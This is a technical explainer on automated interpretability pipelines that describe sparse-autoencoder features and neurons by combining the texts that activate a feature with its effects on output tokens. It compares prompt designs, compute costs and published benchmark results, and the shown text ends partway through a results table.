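# Combining activating examples with output effects in automated feature descriptions

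## What are the two kinds of evidence about a feature?

Automated interpretability is the practice of having one language model describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another represent. Large models have too many parts for people to label by hand. They have millions of neurons, and methods that break their activity into cleaner parts yield even more. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a network with about 34 million such parts on a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An automated pipeline shows a language model evidence about each part and asks for a description of a sentence or two. In most pipelines, the evidence consists of texts on which the part is active. Hybrid pipelines add evidence about how the part affects the model's output, such as which words it makes more likely.

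### Features, encoders and decoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next.

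A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of these vectors, that researchers treat as one unit to describe. At each token the feature has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it is present. The definition is deliberately loose because researchers still disagree about what features are. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework broad enough to cover both single neurons and directions that another network has learned.

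That other network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things at once, and an SAE is an attempt to pull those things apart. It learns to rewrite the model's vector $x$ as a sum of a few features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The right-hand formula is the encoder. It compares $x$ with a learned vector $e_i$, adds a constant $c_i$, and sets any negative result to zero. The result is the activation of feature $i$. The left-hand formula is the decoder, which multiplies each activation by that feature's output direction $d_i$, then adds the products and a constant $b$ to produce a copy of $x$. Training penalises both errors in the copy and feature activation, so most features stay at zero most of the time. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active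 per token on average.

Each feature has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it contributes. Training links the two, since the encoder has to detect the same direction that the decoder writes back. They can still relate to different words, because a direction that appears whenever the model has just processed one word may carry the model's prediction of the next.

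### Texts that activate the feature

One kind of evidence, the activation view, is about which inputs make a feature active. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, OpenAI built the first large pipeline on this evidence, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, and the approach became the norm. Researchers run a large body of text through the model under study, record each feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest values. A second language model, the explainer model, reads those passages and writes a description. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, published a pipeline that marks the activating words inside each passage. In one of its illustrations, the marked phrases in three passages are "over the moon", "till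 the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and an explainer can guess from them that the feature responds to idioms.

The pipeline then scores the description. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In detection scoring, the model only has to identify which whole passages activate the feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a typical small set-up. GPT-4o-mini writes a description from up to ten passages. In a separate call, it sorts ten new texts, five of which activate the feature, and its accuracy is the description's score.

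Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the name MaxAct for the method of describing a feature from the texts that activate it most. Researchers still use activation evidence alone. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies features from a relative of the SAE, asked GPT-4o to state when the "neuron" is active. GPT-4o received ten examples of tokens with the highest activation and fifteen with none, each with five tokens of context on either side.

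MaxAct has some weaknesses even as an account of inputs. EleutherAI found that explainers shown only the top examples write descriptions that are too narrow, and that examples drawn from the whole range of activations give better ones. The result also depends on the text collection. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues were never active over ten million tokens, so an explainer would have no activating examples to read. The most important gap for hybrid pipelines is that activating texts are evidence about what activates a feature, not about how the feature then affects the output.

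### Tokens and text that the feature promotes

The output view is evidence about how an active feature changes what the model predicts or writes. The cheapest way to get it is VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection, which many researchers know as the logit lens. It requires one matrix multiplication:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

$v_f$ is the feature's output direction (for an SAE feature, its decoder direction), LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model applies just before the unembedding, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result $w$ holds one score per token, high for tokens the direction promotes and low for tokens it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer model the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. The top and bottom tokens are rarely equally useful. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom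 and Lin (2024) found that the tokens most promoted by SAE features of GPT-2 small often form a recognisable group, while the most suppressed tokens often have no clear connection to each other.

TokenChange gets its list of tokens by running the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public text collection, and recorded the logits at every position. They ran the same prompts again with the feature clamped, meaning that they overrode its activation with a fixed high value $m$. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary they then averaged the change:

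$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{prompts, positions}} \left( \ell_t^{\,\text{clamped}} - \ell_t^{\,\text{normal}} \right)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and $N$ is the number of positions, here 32 × 32 = 1,024. The explainer model sees the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj "correlative" and TokenChange causal. VocabProj compares two sets of stored weights without changing anything in a running model. Its prediction assumes that the feature's direction reaches the output unchanged, but in a real run the later layers may strengthen that direction, cancel it or turn it into something else. TokenChange clamps the feature and measures the logits, so it includes the effects of those layers. EleutherAI, however, describes the tokens from the same projection as capturing a feature's causal effects. That is fair for the direct path from feature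 to output, but Bloom and Lin warn that the direct path is only part of the effect. How large a part depends on how many layers are left. TokenChange can also mislead, because a clamp that is too strong pushes the model into states it would not reach on ordinary text.

Both methods produce lists of single tokens, while steering produces sentences. A researcher holds the feature at a chosen value while the model writes, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change can build into a theme or a tone. A common method, used in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), changes the feature's activation from $a_i$ to $a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the activation of the most active feature on the prompt and $s$ is the steering strength. Other researchers add the feature's direction to the residual stream itself, as *Qwen-Scope* (2026)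 describes. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), clamping a feature for negative emotions to a high value changed a model's continuation of "Summer is the time of the year where I" from happy and grateful to sorrowful. A list of tokens would not show that shift so plainly, but steered text is slower to produce and much noisier to read. The same paper also reports many features whose label matched neither their activating texts nor their steered output.

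### "Top" and "Max"

Neuronpedia, a public website, has dashboards for a very large number of features, each showing labels and VocabProj scores side by side. Feature 18340 in GPT-2 small comes from an SAE on the residual stream as it enters layer 11, the last layer, counting from zero. Its two stored labels are 'mention of the term "Top" followed by a number' and 'references to rankings or top lists'. Neuronpedia's usual labels come from an explainer that reads the top activating sentences, so these belong to the activation view.

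The promoted tokens have little to do with rankings. The ten highest are "ographical", "ography", "ographic", "ographically", "iaries", "iary", "eka", "ographies", " notch" and "ology". Each can follow "Top", as in topographical, topography, topiary, Topeka, top notch and topology, though this is hard to see from the list alone. The feature seems to activate on "Top" and promote tokens that could complete it as a longer word or a set phrase. Its most suppressed tokens (" Lauder", " daylight", " Judd") share no theme, which is normal.

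Several details favour this reading. None of the ten promoted tokens is a digit, although the first label would lead a reader to expect the 10 of "Top 10". GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so if the feature is active on "Top", a number that comes later cannot have activated it; the explainer noticed the number in the surrounding text. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a direction that merely represented the word "Top" would tend to give "Top" itself a high score, but "Top" is not among the ten. A feature from another SAE, at layer 8 of the same model, fits the pattern too. Neuronpedia labels it 'the term "top"', and its promoted tokens include "most", "ographical", " tier", " drawer" and " shelf".

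For one feature at layer 2 of Google's Gemma-2 9B, the trigger and the promoted tokens agree, so one short label covers both. Its Neuronpedia label begins 'repeated occurrences of the word "Max" or variations thereof'. The tokens it promotes most are " Max", " max", "Max", "max", " MAX" and "MAX", followed by " maximum" and マックス, the Japanese spelling of "Max".

That agreement may be misleading, because layer 2 is near the start of a 42-layer model. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, the VocabProj tokens tended to match the tokens that activate the feature, but amplifying the feature hardly raised those tokens in the output. For example, one layer-8 feature projects to various spellings of "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been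 "primary". The "Max" feature may well likewise promote whatever usually follows "Max". If so, VocabProj has only identified the trigger again, and a TokenChange run would be better evidence about the output.

### Keys and values

The idea that a unit has an input side and an output side comes from work on MLP (feed-forward) layers, the blocks of a language model that contain its neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each neuron pairs a key, the vector it compares with its input, with a value, the vector it adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. In their illustration, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value puts most of the probability on "while". Experts read the 25 training passages that best matched each of 160 keys and found a repeated pattern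 for every key. The researchers also checked how often a value's top token was the next word in the key's best-matching passage. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers of their 16-layer model. The rate rose to 3.5% in the higher layers, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to read a neuron's value vector as a list of tokens. A neuron's effect on a given token is a coefficient that depends on the input, multiplied by a fixed score, which is the product of the value vector and the token's embedding. VocabProj ranks tokens by that fixed score, apart from the rescaling step. Annotators could connect 37% of the top-scoring tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to some concept, against 16% for random vectors, so the lists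 are informative but noisy. An SAE feature has the same two parts, with the encoder as the key and the decoder direction as the value. Later work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons and SAE features directly.

On this account, a description that covers only the key leaves out half of the feature's role. When Templeton and colleagues tested their interpretations of a handful of features, they required that the concept be present whenever the feature is active, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour to match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later applied the same requirements to automatic descriptions, and found that combined descriptions mostly did better on their tests. For example, one feature of Gemma-2 2B is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens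 it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". An explainer given only the activating words would write "events", and one given only the promoted tokens would write "units of time". According to the blog version, the two lists together show that the feature supplies the time word that goes with an event, as in "election year" or "inauguration day".

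## How do pipelines give both kinds of evidence to the explainer?

Hybrid pipelines collect activating texts and promoted tokens in separate steps. Researchers can put both in one prompt, or have the explainer describe each kind of evidence alone and then join the results. They also choose how much of each kind to show, whether to separate promoted tokens from suppressed ones, and how long the answer may be. Each pipeline below gives the explainer the same kinds of evidence in the same format for every feature, and the explainer cannot ask for more or run experiments.

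### One prompt or several

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried both arrangements. In their raw ensemble, the explainer model (GPT-4o mini) receives evidence from several methods in a single call. For activation evidence, they used the five sentences with the highest activations, taken from data published by Neuronpedia and the research lab Transluce. For output evidence, they added the VocabProj list, the TokenChange list or both. With both lists, the prompt contains five sentences and 140 tokens.

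The prompt has one section for each kind of evidence. In the section headed [INPUT], each token of a sentence is on its own line, followed by a tab and its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Most activations are zero, so a shorter list repeats only the active tokens. The section headed [OUTPUT] is a plain list of words. The researchers warn the explainer that this list may contain unrelated terms, symbols and programming jargon, and tell it to look for a theme that the most relevant tokens share.

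The explainer sees a worked example before the feature itself. In the example's [INPUT] section, "aping", the second half of "escaping", has an activation of 10, and "affecting" has one of 3. In the example's answer, the neuron finds present-tense verbs ending in "ing" and then outputs words related to direction or movement. The explainer has to answer in the same form, with one or two sentences that name the trigger and then the effect.

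This prompt describes the listed tokens only as words related to the neuron, without marking which ones the feature promotes and which it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate promoted concepts from suppressed ones. The most suppressed tokens often share no theme, so up to half of the list may be noise. When they do share a theme, the explainer could easily report it as something the feature promotes.

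In the concatenated ensemble, the explainer describes the feature separately from each method's evidence, and the researchers join the descriptions into one text. No single call includes both kinds of evidence, so the reader has to work out how the descriptions are related. For example, one feature in the paper is active mainly in text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. A concatenated description would put these two topics side by side. An explainer with both kinds of evidence in one prompt might notice that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

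Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model summarise the finished descriptions as one. They report that these merged descriptions did consistently worse, but give no figures. One likely reason is that the merging model saw only the descriptions, so it had no sentences or tokens to check a vague or wrong one against. Summaries also tend to lose the specific words that make a description recognisable. The researchers did not test these explanations.

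One of the raw ensembles contains only output evidence. It combines the VocabProj and TokenChange lists and uses the ordinary VocabProj prompt, so the explainer gets no information about what activates the feature. This ensemble is a useful comparison because it provides more evidence than either method alone, but only of one kind.

For most models, they reused the MaxAct descriptions on Neuronpedia instead of writing new ones. To check that this was fair, they regenerated descriptions for 1,080 features from the same activation data. The new descriptions passed their input-based test 48% of the time and Neuronpedia's 46%, a difference within the margin of error. For Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they wrote the MaxAct descriptions themselves because Transluce had used a more elaborate process that writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

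They also had to choose weights for VocabProj, pairing the feature's encoder or decoder direction with the model's embedding or unembedding matrix. They tried all four pairings on a small sample, then compared the two matrices on a larger one. The decoder direction with the unembedding matrix did slightly better. On Gemma-2 2B, 41% of its descriptions passed, against 37% with the embedding matrix, and the confidence intervals overlap. The test also measured how well the descriptions predict activating texts, which is an odd way to judge an output method. A better reason for the choice is that the feature acts on the logits through these two sets of weights.

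### Adding promoted tokens to an existing pipeline

Neuronpedia added output evidence to a pipeline that was already labelling features at scale. It started from its *oai_token-act-pair* method, OpenAI's original method with support for newer models. The explainer receives tokens paired with their activations and often writes long labels, such as "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses".

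In May 2025 Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia created *np_token-act-pair-logits* by making two changes to an earlier version. He showed the explainer the tokens that the feature promotes most, and he asked for shorter answers without filler such as "phrases related to". Some of the resulting labels are as short as "Although" and "network". Others are unhelpful, such as "unclear" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". Because Lin made both changes at once, a better label from this version is not evidence that the tokens helped.

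A month later, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced a method with a new evidence format. The settings page for Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the amounts. The explainer receives:

- the token on which the feature is most active in each text;
- the token that comes immediately after it in each text;
- the ten tokens that the feature promotes most;
- the texts themselves, cut to 24 tokens around the point of highest activation.

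Lin also gives the explainer examples of good short answers and of padding to avoid, and a processing step then tidies the explainer's answer. The pipeline does not use suppressed tokens.

The promoted tokens are sometimes enough to determine a label. Lin gives the example of a feature from layer 21 of a transcoder for Gemma-2 2B. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.) With the older activation-only method, the explainer described this feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens the feature promotes most are all cities, and its new label is "cities".

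The list of following tokens is included for features whose activating tokens have little in common but are followed by the same word or pattern. For one feature at layer 20, the older method produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. In every text, the token after the highest activation was the digit 8, and the new label is "say 8".

Those following tokens come from the activating texts, so they belong to the activation view. They are evidence of what came next in text that people had already written, not of what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Lin notes that this feature's most promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number 8, so the label is a claim about output supported only by activation evidence. It could still be correct, since the model has five more layers in which to turn the feature's direction into a prediction of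 8. A TokenChange run would test this directly, but Lin does not report one.

A few stored labels partly show how explainers use these lists, because the processing step failed to remove some of their reasoning. One label made with this method, for a GPT-2 small feature, reads "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". Another label on Neuronpedia is several hundred words of reasoning about lists with the same kind of names. The feature was most active on words such as "Importance" in "The Importance of Being Earnest" and "Silence" in "The Silence of the Lambs". The explainer first paired each of these words with the one after it and inferred that the feature concerned titles of famous works. It then checked the promoted tokens, which included "of", "et", "quiero" and "Sincerely", and found no clear link to titles. After a dozen or so candidate labels, it settled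 on "famous titles and their continuation", which it based on the texts, with very little added by the promoted tokens.

This is only one feature, and the explainer's written reasoning may not fully describe how it reached its answer. Still, the example suggests that a hybrid pipeline may include output evidence in the prompt without that evidence affecting the label.

Lin thinks the method may miss subtle patterns that develop over longer stretches of text, because it favours short answers and relies heavily on lists of tokens, though he had not found an example of this. His post contains a few successes and no scores, so it is weak evidence about how often the new method does better. Neuronpedia ran the method on the last ten layers of the Gemma-2 2B transcoders. It also offers a simpler version, *np_max-act*, which uses the activating texts and tokens but no logits. Comparing the two versions'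 labels for the same features would be a reasonable way to start finding out what the promoted tokens contribute.

### The labels in Anthropic's graphs

Neuronpedia's settings page describes np_max-act-logits as an attempt to replicate the automated labelling from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another, and ultimately the output, while a model processes one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* and labelled the features in their graphs by hand. They sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

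The researchers found it easy to label features that respond to particular tokens, which are common in early layers, and features that promote particular tokens, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and took more work. For these, the researchers could look at the activating texts, the tokens that the feature directly promotes and suppresses, and the other features it is connected to.

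Those connections can show which part of a feature's meaning matters. In one experiment, a model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation, so their activating texts would suggest three slightly different labels. But all three had positive connections to the same later features, and only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt. The researchers therefore treated the three as a unit.

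Neuronpedia's explainer receives texts and promoted tokens, but not connections between features. It also copies a method that Anthropic's researchers used only occasionally, for first drafts. Their paper is good evidence that people find both texts and promoted tokens useful when labeling features, but not that an automated explainer can combine them as well as a person can.

### Random contexts and layer depth

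A pipeline from ByteDance gives the explainer more background than the others do. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it for *SAE Interprets MoE*, a study of what each expert does in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The one they studied, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. The researchers trained SAEs with about a million features each on the outputs of three layers, and worked out which experts were mainly responsible for each feature's activation. For each expert in layer 30, they then sampled up to 2,000 of its features and had GPT-5.5 describe them, which could mean as many as 256,000 descriptions for that layer.

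For each feature, the pipeline ran the model on 1.5 billion tokens of text and collected passages from a 64-token window around each activation. The explainer receives ten of these passages, with activation values for individual tokens. Five have the highest activations, and the other five are a random sample of the rest.

Zhuo and colleagues added the random passages because the top ones were often nearly identical, and the explainer tended to describe whatever surface pattern they shared. Suppose a feature responds to polite refusals in general, but its five strongest passages all contain the words "I'm afraid I can't". An explainer that sees only those five would probably describe the phrase. A few weaker examples with different wording would make the broader description more likely. EleutherAI had found the same problem with top examples and also addressed it by showing a wider range.

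The random passages cover a wider range of activations, but some may have little to do with the feature's main role. By construction, they all activate the feature less strongly than the top five do, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that weak activations often mix several meanings. Including both sets in the prompt is a sensible compromise, since the explainer can check a pattern from the strong examples against the weak ones.

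The output evidence comes from VocabProj. The explainer sees the ten most promoted and the ten most suppressed tokens in two separate lists, each token with its rank and logit value. These lists are much shorter and more clearly labeled than the raw ensemble of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Zhuo and colleagues also warn the explainer that the tokens can be noisy, especially in early layers.

The prompt then gives the feature's layer number, the total number of layers, and a short guide to what features at each depth tend to be like. According to this guide, early layers mostly contain features for particular words and local patterns, middle layers contain more abstract ones, and late layers contain features that directly shape the next token. The researchers describe this information as a tiebreaker that clear evidence should override.

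This guidance is reasonable for a person, but it makes the labels less useful for comparing layers. An explainer told that late layers tend to hold output features may favour an output label for an ambiguous feature in a late layer. A researcher who then found more output labels in late layers would partly be measuring the effect of the prompt.

Finally, the explainer writes a phrase of two to six words and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. It may answer "Uninterpretable" if it finds no consistent pattern. The rating could help users decide which labels to check, but Zhuo and colleagues do not report whether high-confidence labels are more accurate. They also did not compare their labels with ones made from activating texts alone.

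One of their features shows why full passages are worth including along with lists of tokens. It is active only on "<=" symbols that belong to a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The symbol alone would give an explainer very little information, but GPT-5.5 produced the label "Binary search loop condition" from the surrounding code.

### The designs side by side

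| Design | Activation evidence | Output evidence | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble, Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Top 5 sentences, with an activation for every token | VocabProj (50 top and 50 bottom tokens), TokenChange (20 and 20), or both; promoted and suppressed not distinguished | One or two sentences on trigger and effect |
| Concatenated ensemble, Gur-Arieh and colleagues | A finished MaxAct description | Finished VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions | The descriptions joined together |
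| np_token-act-pair-logits, Neuronpedia | Tokens paired with activations | Most promoted tokens | Short phrase |
| np_max-act-logits, Neuronpedia | 24 tokens around each peak, the peak tokens, and the tokens after them | 10 most promoted tokens | Short phrase |
| np_max-act, Neuronpedia | 24 tokens around each peak, and the peak tokens | None | Short phrase |
| ByteDance pipeline, Zhuo and colleagues | Top 5 and 5 random passages, with activations | 10 promoted and 10 suppressed tokens, in separate lists | Two to six words and a confidence rating |

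All of the hybrid designs can use VocabProj, but only Gur-Arieh and colleagues use TokenChange. The Neuronpedia and ByteDance explainers therefore receive no evidence from runs in which someone changed the feature. Their evidence about output effects is a prediction from the stored weights, which is least reliable in early layers. None of the designs gives the explainer text generated under steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate such text, but only to score finished descriptions.

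The designs also differ in how much of the evidence the answer can include. Two sentences can describe both a trigger and an effect, but a phrase of two to six words can usually describe only one. An explainer given both must therefore often choose, and its choice depends on the instructions in its prompt. Short labels do suit the purposes of these pipelines. Neuronpedia displays them in crowded diagrams, and Zhuo and colleagues counted the words in thousands of them to find each expert's main themes.

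### What the output view costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how much computation it takes to describe every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B. They counted FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. MaxAct came to $3.9 \times 10^{16}$, VocabProj to $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ and TokenChange to $9.9 \times 10^{13}$. On those figures, a pipeline that already uses MaxAct can add both output methods for about 1% more:

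$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{14} + 9.9 \times 10^{13}}{3.9 \times 10^{16}} \approx 0.0097$$

The estimate for MaxAct assumes a fairly small text collection of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, the amount Neuronpedia uses. The researchers estimate that the difference would be seven to eight orders of magnitude with a collection as large as The Pile. They also estimate that SAE features require roughly ten times as much computation as neurons under every method, so the ratios between methods stay the same.

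The VocabProj figure follows from the dimensions of Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers with 9,216 MLP neurons each, or almost 240,000 in all. Each neuron has an output direction of 2,304 numbers, which VocabProj multiplies by an unembedding matrix with 256,000 rows. At two operations for each pair of numbers, the total is $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. VocabProj may add a somewhat larger share to MaxAct's compute than the estimates suggest, because the researchers assumed six operations per model parameter for each token, which is the usual figure for training. Running a model takes about two, and with that assumption VocabProj adds about 2% instead of 0.7%, which is still very little.

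The TokenChange figure is harder to accept because it seems to cover only one feature. The MaxAct estimate is for 3.2 million tokens, or about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token. At that rate, TokenChange's $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs would process roughly 8,100 tokens. Running 32 prompts of 128 tokens twice, once normally and once with a feature clamped, takes almost exactly that many (8,192). The normal run can be reused for every feature, but each feature needs its own clamped run.

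With the 32 prompts of 32 tokens that the researchers used, one clamped run takes about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs. Running all 240,000 neurons takes about $3 \times 10^{18}$, more than 70 times as many as MaxAct uses. Starting each run at the clamped neuron's layer could save about half of this, but TokenChange would still need far more compute than MaxAct.

The 1% figure is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two for VocabProj, but probably not for TokenChange across a whole model. TokenChange takes little compute for a modest number of features. For Gemma-2 2B, it takes less compute than collecting the activating texts when there are fewer than about 3,000 features to describe. A large pipeline could run VocabProj on every feature and reserve TokenChange for features where VocabProj is least reliable or whose labels somebody plans to use for steering.

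These estimates also leave out the explainer model. A raw ensemble needs one explainer call per feature, with a long prompt, while a concatenated ensemble needs a separate call for each method. If the MaxAct descriptions already exist, as they did on Neuronpedia, the concatenated ensemble can reuse them and needs new calls only for the output descriptions. The raw ensemble must start again from the original sentences. At ByteDance's scale of up to 256,000 descriptions for one layer, the calls to GPT-5.5 may well have cost more than the work on the model under study.

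## How much better are combined descriptions?

Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025. They compared descriptions of about 12,000 features and scored each description twice, once on the inputs that activate the feature and once on the feature's effect on the output. They claim that combined descriptions do best on both scores. Combined descriptions do mostly beat MaxAct, the usual method, though the gain varies from almost nothing to 16 points. But when each score is compared with the best single method for that score, the ensembles of all three methods win on both scores for only three of the seven kinds of feature tested.

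### Models and features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied four models: Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, its chat-tuned version Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and GPT-2 small. For all but Llama Instruct, they used SAEs that other groups had trained on the residual stream and on the MLP layers. The Gemma SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, the Llama SAEs about 32,000, and the GPT-2 SAEs about 32,000 or 128,000. They drew 40 features at random from each layer of each SAE, which gave them 4,160 features for Gemma, 2,560 for Llama and 2,880 for GPT-2. For Llama Instruct, they instead drew 80 MLP neurons from each of the 32 layers, for a total of 2,560.

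### The input-based score

Simulation and detection scoring test a description on existing texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write new ones:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral sentences that should not.
2. The researchers run all ten sentences through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation in each.
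3. They average the five values in each group. The description passes if the average for the activating sentences is higher.

If $a(x, t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ of sentence $x$, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \max_t a(x_i^{\text{act}}, t) \;>\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \max_t a(x_i^{\text{neut}}, t)$$

A method's score is the percentage of features whose descriptions pass. The prompt requires Gemini to write specific, literal examples that include words from the description, and neutral sentences that are completely unrelated to it. Gemini does not have to cover everything the description mentions.

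This test is easy to pass. Suppose a description mentions the word "Max", and the feature is active on one "Max" in one of the five activating sentences and inactive everywhere else. The description passes because the average activation is above zero for the activating sentences and zero for the neutral ones. A description that is far too narrow can also pass, because the test includes no texts that activate the feature but don't fit the description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how features behave.

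The score of a useless description also depends on the kind of feature. SAE features are inactive on most text, so a useless description will usually produce two averages of zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so one average will nearly always be higher than the other, and a useless description should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of why the input-based scores for Llama Instruct's neurons are so high. Comparing methods on the same kind of feature is therefore safer than comparing scores across kinds.

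### The output-based score

The output-based score tests whether a judge, another language model, can use a feature's description to recognise text the model produces when steered with that feature. The researchers clamp the feature at a fixed value while the model continues each of three short prompts ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") for up to 25 tokens. Repeating this at four values gives a set of 12 texts. They produce two more sets in the same way from two other features chosen at random. The judge reads the description and all 36 texts, then picks the set that matches. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

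The same clamping value can be barely noticeable for one feature and ruin the text for another. To make the features comparable, the researchers chose values by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities, which they measured with the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ under steering and $q_t$ is its normal probability. $D$ is zero if steering changes nothing. The researchers averaged $D$ over the prompts and looked for clamping values that brought the average to 0.25 and 0.5. As a rough guide, if a model were choosing between two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.25 would mean raising one of them from 50% to about 84%, and 0.5 would mean raising it to about 95% (with natural logarithms).

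For each target, the researchers clamped the feature to one positive and one negative value, so in half of the texts they pushed it in the opposite direction. One example has the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive values, the model wrote about a contagious epidemic, a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative values, it wrote about two films from the 1990s and instructions for software development. Those texts contain almost nothing that the judge could match with the description. Negative values are also unnatural for an SAE feature, whose activation never falls below zero in an ordinary run. The negative texts probably make the score noisier for every method, and the researchers call the output-based evaluation "fairly noisy".

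They also tried stronger steering, with targets of 0.5 and 1, on 800 Gemma features. The results were similar, but more of the text broke down. For a feature about buying things, the model sometimes wrote little except "purchase" over and over.

It is unclear which model was the judge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues name Gemini 1.5 Pro in the January 2025 preprint and GPT-4o mini in the May 2025 revision, where they say they chose it to save money. Yet scores such as 49.2% for MaxAct on Gemma's residual-stream features are identical in both versions, so one version probably names the wrong model. If the judge was GPT-4o mini, the same model wrote the descriptions and judged them.

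### Results

The main results cover four kinds of feature. Each cell shows the input-based score followed by the output-based score, in percent. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.2 to ±2.8 points. MaxAct++ is the researchers' name for Transluce's more elaborate version of MaxAct.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
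|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Raw, MaxAct + VocabProj | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| Raw, MaxAct + TokenChange | 67.0 / 61.9 | 56.4 / 46.2 | 37.2 / 68.0 | 87.2 / 41.7 |
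| Raw, VocabProj + TokenChange | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| Raw, all three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Concatenated, all three | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report results for three more kinds of feature in an appendix, where the intervals range from ±1.4 to ±2.9 points. The GPT-2 results cover only the 32,000-feature SAEs.

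| Method | Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE | GPT-2 small, residual SAE | GPT-2 small, MLP SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
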